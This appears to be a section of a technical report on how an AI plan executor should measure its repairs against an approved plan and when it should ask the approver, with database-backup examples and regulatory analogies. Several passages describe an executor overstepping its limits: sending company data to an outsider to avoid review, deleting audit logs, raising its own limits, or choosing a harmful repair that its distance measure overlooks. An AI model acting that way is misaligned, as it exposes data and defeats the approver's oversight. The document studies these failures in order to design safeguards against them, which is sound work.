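### How many judgements the test needs

A measure that guesses will match about half the choices. Suppose the organisation wants to detect a measure that is right 60% of the time. It accepts a 5% chance of mistaking a guessing measure for one that is better or worse than chance, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the real difference. The standard values for these two requirements are 1.96 and 0.84. The number of judgements is then approximately

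*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]²

= [(0.980 + 0.412) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

A measure that matched people's judgements only by chance would match 97 of the 194 on average, and would match at least 111, or 83 or fewer, only about 5% of the time. A measure that matches 60% of the time would average 116 matches and reach 111 in about four tests out of five.

| True agreement | Judgements needed |
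|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

The same calculation works for comparing two measures, but it counts only the pairs on which they disagree. If an organisation chose pairs at random and the measures disagreed on a fifth of them, it would need 970 judgements to get 194 useful ones.

The judgements must also be independent, and ten answers from one person usually aren't. Someone who cares about logs will tend to favour the same measure each time. If each person gives *m* answers and the correlation between one person's answers is *ρ*, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten answers per person and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the test needs 544 judgements, which takes 55 people. The 200 judgements from twenty people would provide only as much information as about 71 independent ones.

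An organisation that also uses the answers to set weights, such as the weight on "logs kept", needs to check those weights on separate plans. Otherwise its results would have the same weakness as the 90% figure in the car study.

### How the test can mislead

Some participants will choose without having read the approved plan. Felder and colleagues ran 32 planning sessions, half with Waypoint and half with an ordinary plan mode, and in 7 of them the developer made no request, correction or comment about the plan. Of 12 people interviewed for *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, four read the AI's plan first, while five went mainly to the draft the AI had produced. People who answer at random pull every measure's rate of agreement with participants towards 50%. If half the participants guess and a measure matches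 the other half's choices 70% of the time, its overall agreement rate is 60%.

Asking participants a short question before they see the repairs, such as where the approved plan puts the backup, can identify those who didn't read the plan. Sreedharan and colleagues similarly asked participants to describe the route they expected, and counted only 22 of 34 responses. For a re-approval test, it is better to report non-readers separately than to discard them, because an organisation's real approvers probably include some. Participants also shouldn't edit the plans during the test, since He and colleagues found that users' changes often made good plans worse.

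How the test presents a repair can also decide the result. PURGE looks like a small change in a list of steps, where it adds one line to the approved plan, but the missing logs stand out in a table of final states. Showing every participant both the steps and the effects reduces this problem, and varying which comes first would show whether the order matters. All participants should also know about the same alternatives, because surprise seems to depend on them.

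The reasons participants give after choosing are weaker evidence than their choices. Someone who rejects PURGE may say the logs were always important, even if they thought of them only after seeing the deletion. The objection may still be sound, since people often rely on things they have never considered, but it can't show what they based their original approval on. The approval record can show this if participants fill it in before seeing any repair. But filling it in may draw their attention to the logs, so a random half of the participants should approve the plan without a record. If the two halves choose differently, the record is changing what people notice.

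An average can also hide disagreement between approvers. Suppose half the participants choose SPLIT over PURGE 90% of the time because they need the logs, and the other half choose it only 30% of the time because they don't. Outcome distance is right 60% of the time overall, but for the second group it is right only 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while action distance is right 70% of the time. Kulkarni and colleagues found this kind of disagreement on two of their eight questions, including whether the car should signal as soon as it starts to drift from the centre of its lane. Eleven of the 20 drivers said no, and the researchers left both questions out of the model. That is sensible when building one model of an average driver, but a plan repair needs the approval of a particular person.

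The organisation should therefore group the results by what participants wrote in their approval records. Splitting 194 independent judgements into two equal groups gives 97 in each, which is enough to detect agreement of about 64% but not 60%. If the best measure differs between groups, the organisation has a reason to use different measures for different approvers, even if one measure has the highest average.

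## Turning the chosen measure into a rule for the executor

Before an executor can follow a distance measure, someone must decide which measure applies, what that measure may not override, and when the executor should stop and ask. The table below gives the scores of the three repairs. In every row, a lower score means a smaller or less harmful change.

| Measure | PURGE | OUTSIDE | SPLIT | Smallest |
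|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed actions, count | 1 | 2 | 3 | PURGE |
| Changed actions, Jaccard | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.375 | PURGE |
| Changed actions, ordered share | 0.077 | 0.167 | 0.231 | PURGE |
| Causal links | 0.273 | 0.364 | 0.462 | PURGE |
| Causal links, any supplier | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.333 | PURGE |
| States, step by step | 0.605 | 0.242 | 0.350 | OUTSIDE |
| States, aligned | 2.45 | 1.45 | 0 | SPLIT |
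| States, by clock time | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | SPLIT |
| Final state | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 | SPLIT |
| Steps and final state, equal weights (1 − plan proximity) | 0.122 | 0.167 | 0.115 | SPLIT |
| Expected extra harm | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.98 | SPLIT |
| Shared resources | 0.114 | 0.063 | 0.107 | OUTSIDE |
| Broken promises, both approvers | 1 | 1 | 0 | SPLIT |

Scores are comparable only within a row, and the number of rows an option comes first in should not decide the choice. SPLIT comes first in six rows and PURGE in five, but all five of PURGE's rows are variants of counting steps or links, and adding two more such variants would put PURGE ahead. The choice of row should depend on what the approver relied on.

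| What the approver relied on | Measure | What someone must settle at approval | Smallest repair here |
|---|---|---|---|
| The listed steps | Changed actions, with dropped and added steps shown separately | The list of permitted actions | PURGE |
| The reasons for the steps | Causal links, whichever action supplies the fact | Every reason, as a precondition or goal | PURGE |
| Conditions along the way | Aligned states, with a penalty for delay | The facts to track and the size of the penalty | SPLIT |
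| The result | Weighted count of facts that differ at the end | The facts and their weights | SPLIT |
| What others will now do | Penalties for broken promises | The promises, and which of them nobody may break | SPLIT |

The audit approver relied on a result (the logs), and the in-house approver on a condition along the way (who holds the data).

| Approver | Would refuse | Would accept | Choice by the matching measure | Choice by changed actions |
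|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | PURGE | OUTSIDE, SPLIT | SPLIT | OUTSIDE |
| In-house | OUTSIDE | SPLIT; perhaps PURGE | SPLIT | PURGE |

The "perhaps" marks the gap about the logs in the in-house approver's record. Similarly, the audit approver never mentioned the outside copy. SPLIT wins under the audit approver's record only because the final-state measure still counts that copy as a change. Counting unmentioned facts is a sensible default. If they counted for nothing, OUTSIDE and SPLIT would tie at 0.

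### Three ways to combine measures

Most approvers rely on more than one feature of a plan, so a rule usually has to combine measures. It can set fixed limits on certain facts and use one distance to rank the repairs that stay within those limits. It can put the measures in a strict order, so that a later one matters only when the earlier ones tie. Or it can rank repairs by a weighted sum of the measures.

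With fixed limits, improvements elsewhere can't make up for a breach. The limits are also easy to read, so an approver can object to "no outside company holds the data" without knowing any formula. But they may leave no repair. If vault C fills up too, SPLIT is impossible, and the two approvers' records together rule out PURGE and OUTSIDE. That is tolerable if the executor can ask a person. Fixed limits also protect only what somebody has listed, and they ignore scale, so a repair that exposes one customer's record for a second fails in the same way as one that hands over the whole database.

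A strict priority order needs no weights. For example, *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), which governs clinical trials of medicines, requires that participants' rights, safety, dignity and well-being "prevail over all other interests", however useful the data would be.

Unlike fixed limits, a strict order always selects a repair, which can be a drawback. Suppose the executor compares repairs first by broken promises and then by changed actions, and SPLIT is unavailable. PURGE and OUTSIDE each break one promise, so the executor chooses PURGE because it changes fewer actions, and deletes the logs that the auditors are waiting for.

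A strict order can also give too much importance to tiny differences. If aligned state distance comes first, a repair that scores 1.44 beats one that scores 1.45, even if it changes twenty more actions. Treating close scores as ties seems like the obvious remedy, but it can make the ranking circular. Suppose state differences below 0.1 count as ties, and the number of changed actions breaks them:

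| Repair | State distance | Changed actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 3 |
| B | 0.08 | 2 |
| C | 0.16 | 1 |

B beats A because their state distances count as tied and B changes fewer actions. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because A's state distance is 0.16 lower, too large a gap to count as a tie. The executor's choice therefore depends on which pair it compares first. Rounding every score to fixed bands before comparing prevents this cycle, though two nearly equal scores may still fall on opposite sides of a boundary. Strict orders work best when the first measure is coarse, such as the number of broken promises.

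A weighted sum uses all the information and lets a large gain on one measure outweigh a small loss on another. Ordinary planners can also minimise it. But someone has to choose the weights, and small changes in them can reverse the result, as happens with plan proximity. Many small gains can outweigh a serious breach.

Weighted sums have another, less obvious problem, which is that some compromises can't win at any weight. Let *w* be the weight on the number of changed actions and 1 − *w* the weight on aligned state distance. The totals are:

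- PURGE: *w* + 2.45(1 − *w*)
- OUTSIDE: 2*w* + 1.45(1 − *w*)
- SPLIT: 3*w*

SPLIT has the lowest total when *w* is below about 0.55, and PURGE has the lowest above that. OUTSIDE never has the lowest total, although it comes second on both measures and neither of the others beats it on both. Few people would miss it here, but in another plan most approvers might pick the repair in the middle.

For most approved plans, fixed limits followed by one distance are the safest combination, with a strict order kept for breaking ties. The in-house approver's rule could read:

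1. Reject any repair that puts the data outside the company at any time, or that switches traffic without a backup.
2. From the rest, choose the repair with the smallest aligned state distance.
3. If several tie, choose the one that adds the fewest actions.
4. Ask before carrying it out if it exceeds the limit on changes, or if it does something irreversible to anything the record doesn't mention.

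### When a repair goes back to the approver

The limit in step 4 depends on two costs, that of asking and that of carrying out a repair the approver would have refused. Let *c* be the cost of asking, *H* the harm from an unwanted repair, and *p* the chance that the approver would refuse. Asking is worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *c*, which means when

*p* > *c*/*H*

Suppose asking a question takes 50 units of time and attention, and undoing an unwanted repair takes 1,000. The executor should then ask whenever the chance of refusal is above 5%. A test can estimate that chance by asking approvers whether their approval still stands after a repair. If 1% withdraw it after one changed action, 4% after two and 11% after three, the executor can change up to two actions without asking.

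The test has to be fairly large to support such a limit. Even if nobody refuses, it takes 59 independent judgements to be 95% confident that the true refusal rate is below 5%, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

This method stops working for irreversible harm. If the unwanted repair would cost 100,000, the executor should ask whenever the chance of refusal is above 0.05%. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 judgements without a refusal, which no organisation is likely to collect for one type of repair. Irreversible actions therefore need their own rule, such as always asking unless the approver has already agreed to that action.

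Another approach starts from Tewari's penalty, or price, for each changed action, which decided whether the detour on the grid was worthwhile. Tewari works at an investment firm that focuses on AI and fitted the model to no data, so its value lies in the derivations, which are short enough to check. Let *V* be the value of the best new plan, *Δ* the value lost by repairing the old plan instead, and *σ* the price per changed action. With the letter r for repair and n for a new plan, *c* is the cost of computing each option and *D* its distance from the old plan. The two options are worth

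repair: *V* − *Δ* − *c*ᵣ − *σD*ᵣ

new plan: *V* − *c*ₙ − *σD*ₙ

When the new plan changes more actions than the repair does, the repair is at least as good if

*σ* ≥ (*Δ* + *c*ᵣ − *c*ₙ) / (*D*ₙ − *D*ᵣ)

The numerator is what the executor gives up by repairing, and the denominator is the number of changes it avoids. In Tewari's illustrative settings, repairing a thirty-action plan with damage to half the actions loses 2.83 in quality, uses 2.61 in computation and changes 3.75 actions. A new plan uses 3 in computation and changes 24 actions. Repair is then the better choice if the penalty per changed action is at least (2.83 + 2.61 − 3)/20.25, or about 0.12. If new plans required no computation, the threshold would rise to 5.44/20.25, or about 0.27.

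If making a new plan takes no computation and the penalty on change is zero, the new plan is worth *V* and the repair is worth *V* − *Δ* − *c*ᵣ. The executor should then discard the old plan at every disturbance, unless *Δ* and *c*ᵣ are both zero. Only a penalty on change would keep an approved plan in place. An organisation that wants a capable executor to keep to approved plans has to include that penalty in the rule, because saving computation will no longer be a reason to keep them.

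The model assumes that a new plan is generally further from the old one, but this may not be true for a planner like Resa, which penalizes changes.

In practice, approving even a small change also takes some fixed effort, since someone has to reopen the plan and remember what it was for. Tewari adds a version in which any revision incurs a penalty of *σ*₀ for the new review plus *σ*₁ for each changed action. The fixed part is the same for a repair and a new plan, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, but it makes both less attractive relative to the model's remaining option of abandoning the job or handing it to a person.

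If that option is worth *S*, a repair is better as long as

*D*ᵣ < (*V* − *S* − *Δ* − *c*ᵣ − *σ*₀) / *σ*₁

This bound isn't a safe limit on changes to a plan, because it rises with the value of the job. Suppose *V* is 40, *S* is 30, the repair's losses and costs total 2, and *σ*₀ and *σ*₁ are both 2. Repair is then worthwhile for fewer than three changed actions. If the job becomes more important and *V* rises to 60, the bound rises to thirteen. The repair may be worth more, but an approver's agreement to a plan doesn't cover more changes just because the job matters more. It's better to use the formula to decide whether a repair is worth proposing, and the chance of refusal to decide whether to ask. The model also includes no review cost for the remaining option, so anyone who counts handing the job to a person as that option has to subtract the person's time from *S*.

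A limit on changes made without review can give the executor a reason to avoid asking questions. Suppose repairs of up to two changed actions need no review, and the executor adds a penalty for review to any larger repair. In the audit approver example, with *σ*₀ at 10 and *σ*₁ at 1, OUTSIDE has a total penalty of 2 and SPLIT has 13, so the executor would send the company's data to an outsider to avoid asking a question. The executor should instead choose the best repair without counting the review penalty, and only then check whether that repair needs approval.

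### How regulators draw the line

Institutions that approve plans for medical research and devices have the same problem, because trials and devices change after approval. Neither the European nor the American rules set the threshold by counting changed lines.

The European Union's clinical trials regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after authorisation that is likely to have a substantial impact on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability of the data. The organisation running the trial may not make such a change until the authorities approve it. Replacing the principal investigator at one site counts as substantial, although it may change only a name in the documents. A long rewrite of the documents doesn't count if it affects neither the participants nor the data.

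Assessing a change to the scientific part of a trial that runs in several countries can take 38 days after the authorities confirm that the application is complete, and they may add up to 31 more if they need further information. A delay that long is a good reason to reserve review for changes that matter.

The application must describe the change, the reasons for it, and its consequences for participants and data. An executor's request to an approver could follow the same pattern. For example, "replace step 1 with two backups" is the change, "vault A is full" is the reason, and "a restoration will need both vaults" is the consequence. A list of differences between the two plans would show only the change.

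National authorities add some useful detail. In the Netherlands, CCMO's *Types of modifications* explains that the sponsor decides whether a change is substantial, using the regulation's definitions, and that most other changes can wait until the next substantial one. Germany's Paul-Ehrlich-Institut describes a middle category of changes that are not substantial but matter to the authorities supervising the trial. The same division suits plan repairs:

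- **Ask first** if the repair touches a protected fact, does something irreversible or exceeds the limit.
- **Tell the approver at once** if the repair is within the limit but affects something the approver is watching, such as the expected time of the outage.
- **Record it for the next review** if it does neither.

Letting the sponsor classify its own changes is riskier when the sponsor's role is filled by an AI system that behaves as if it wants to finish the job. A separate, ordinary program should compute the distance and check the limits.

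In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks whether a change to a medical device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) applies this test to non-software changes. A 510(k) is the notification by which a manufacturer shows that a device is equivalent to one already on the market. The guidance covers improvements as well as harm, so a manufacturer that changes a device to make it significantly safer probably has to submit a new 510(k). By the same reasoning, the executor would send a large repair to the approver even if it predicts a better result, since the prediction may be wrong.

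The guidance also treats opposite changes differently. Relabelling a single-use device as reusable probably requires a new submission, but relabelling a reusable device as single-use probably doesn't, because the original review already considered the risks of using it once. The usual distances, such as Jaccard and Hamming, can't express this difference because they are the same in both directions. Moving a backup from an outside vault to the company's own vault gets the same score as moving it the other way. An approval rule should be stricter about repairs that need new permissions or expose data to more people than about repairs that need fewer permissions or expose data to fewer people.

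The US regulator also accepts changes agreed in advance. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an approved "predetermined change control plan". FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, explains what such a plan should contain for AI-enabled devices:

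- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing it, with criteria it has to meet
- an assessment of its benefits and risks, alone and together with the other changes

A change falls within the agreement only if the plan lists it and the manufacturer follows the protocol. If a listed change fails its criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer records this and doesn't introduce the change. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. It also suggests limiting the range of changes that software makes automatically.

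The approver of the database plan could agree to a repair in the same way: "If vault A is full, split the backup between vaults B and C, provided that a test restoration from both halves works." The executor could then use SPLIT without computing any distance. If the test restoration failed, the agreement would not cover the repair, even though the approver had named it.

The comparison is limited because the US law requires the device to be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a manufacturer can always leave it as it is, whereas a plan repair begins because the approved plan no longer works. No list can cover every way a plan might break, so the executor still needs a distance measure and a limit for the cases the list leaves out.

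### Repeated repairs

A long job may need several repairs, each within the limit. Suppose each repair replaces a different step of the six-step database plan, and each replacement counts as two changes. After five repairs, the plan is ten changes from the approved plan and keeps only one of its steps. A limit of four changes from the previous version would let the executor make all five repairs without asking, whereas a limit of four changes from the approved plan would require it to ask before the third.

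Five such repairs can leave the plan at most ten changes from the approved one. If the executor moves the backup from vault A to vault B and later from B to C, the plan is still only two changes from the approved one. Measuring from the approved plan, rather than adding up the individual repairs, therefore avoids penalising an executor for revising the same step several times.

The comparison has to include actions the executor has already carried out. Suppose the executor backs up to the outside company, then finds that vault A has room again and returns to the original step. The remaining plan is now identical to the approved one, but the outside company has a copy of the data. Comparing the completed actions and remaining steps together with the approved plan shows the extra backup.

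The FDA's 2017 guidance handles devices the same way. At each change, the manufacturer compares the new version with the device as last cleared, not with the previous version, and submits a new notification once the cumulative effect reaches the threshold. If it makes several changes at once, it assesses them separately and together. The U.S. Code has a similar rule for changes agreed in advance. A manufacturer that wants to show equivalence to an existing device must use the version from before those changes. According to the FDA, a changed version can become a basis for comparison after the agency clears it in a later submission.

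The baseline for plan repairs should move only when the approver accepts a repair. The repaired plan then becomes the approved plan, and later distances start from it. A repair that the executor makes within its limit doesn't move the baseline.

A plan can still drift through a series of small changes, each easily approved. The 2017 guidance partly addresses this problem by requiring that a new notification also describe earlier changes that were too minor to require one, if the original notification would have covered such details. Similarly, an executor that asks about its third repair should list the first two and show how far the plan has moved from the version the approver first accepted.

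Tewari gives a separate reason to stop patching eventually. In Tewari's model, each repair adds "patch debt", a running cost of working with a patched plan. If this debt grows beyond the extra cost of a new plan, the best policy is to make a limited number of repairs and then rebuild. If it levels off below that point, patching forever can be the best policy. Tewari assumes that every repair adds debt but acknowledges that some repairs tidy a plan up. A rebuilt plan usually differs greatly from the approved one, so it should go back to the approver.

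### Ties, dead ends and omissions

Some ties are harmless. If vaults B and C each have room for a full backup and the approver has no preference between them, the executor can use either. Choosing in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, makes the choice easy to reproduce. The tie between PURGE and OUTSIDE on final states is more serious. Before breaking a tie, the executor should compare the facts each repair changes and the permissions it needs. If these differ in a way the approver's record doesn't resolve, the executor should ask the approver. It should also treat two scores as tied if the gap between them is smaller than the likely error in the estimates behind them.

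When no repair falls within the limit, the executor should tell the approver which condition or limit prevented one, and it can include the closest repair it found. The approver can then decide whether to relax a condition, accept a larger change or allow a longer search. If nobody answers, the executor shouldn't raise its own limit.

Waiting for an answer may break the plan. At step 1, the database service is still running, so a delay does little harm. If the plan breaks after step 2, the service stays down for as long as the executor waits. The approval should therefore include a safe way to pause from each stage, for example by restarting the service on the old server during the wait.

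The hardest case is a repair that scores well only because the measure leaves something out. PURGE scores well this way on changed actions, as does skipping the backup on causal links when nobody has recorded what the backup is for. Comparing several measures gives some warning, since PURGE ranks first on actions and last on aligned states. But SPLIT ranks last on actions and first on aligned states, so disagreement between measures is a reason to examine a repair more closely, not to reject it.

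A planner that guarantees the smallest distance is more likely than a person comparing a few options to choose a plan with a serious effect that the model omits, because it searches more candidates. Suppose 1% of working plans have such an effect, and that the omission makes them look closest. With three candidates, the chance of including at least one of these plans is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. With 300 candidates, it is about 95%, and the executor would then choose one of them.

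The executor should therefore check the winning repair without relying on the measure that selected it. It can list everything the repair creates, changes, deletes or shares, including things that no formula tracks, and compare the list with the approver's record. For PURGE, the list includes "deletes the old logs permanently". If the record doesn't cover an item like that, the executor asks. Whatever the answer, someone should add the missing fact to the measure and rescore any earlier repairs it might affect, because the executor may already have made one that the approver would have refused.
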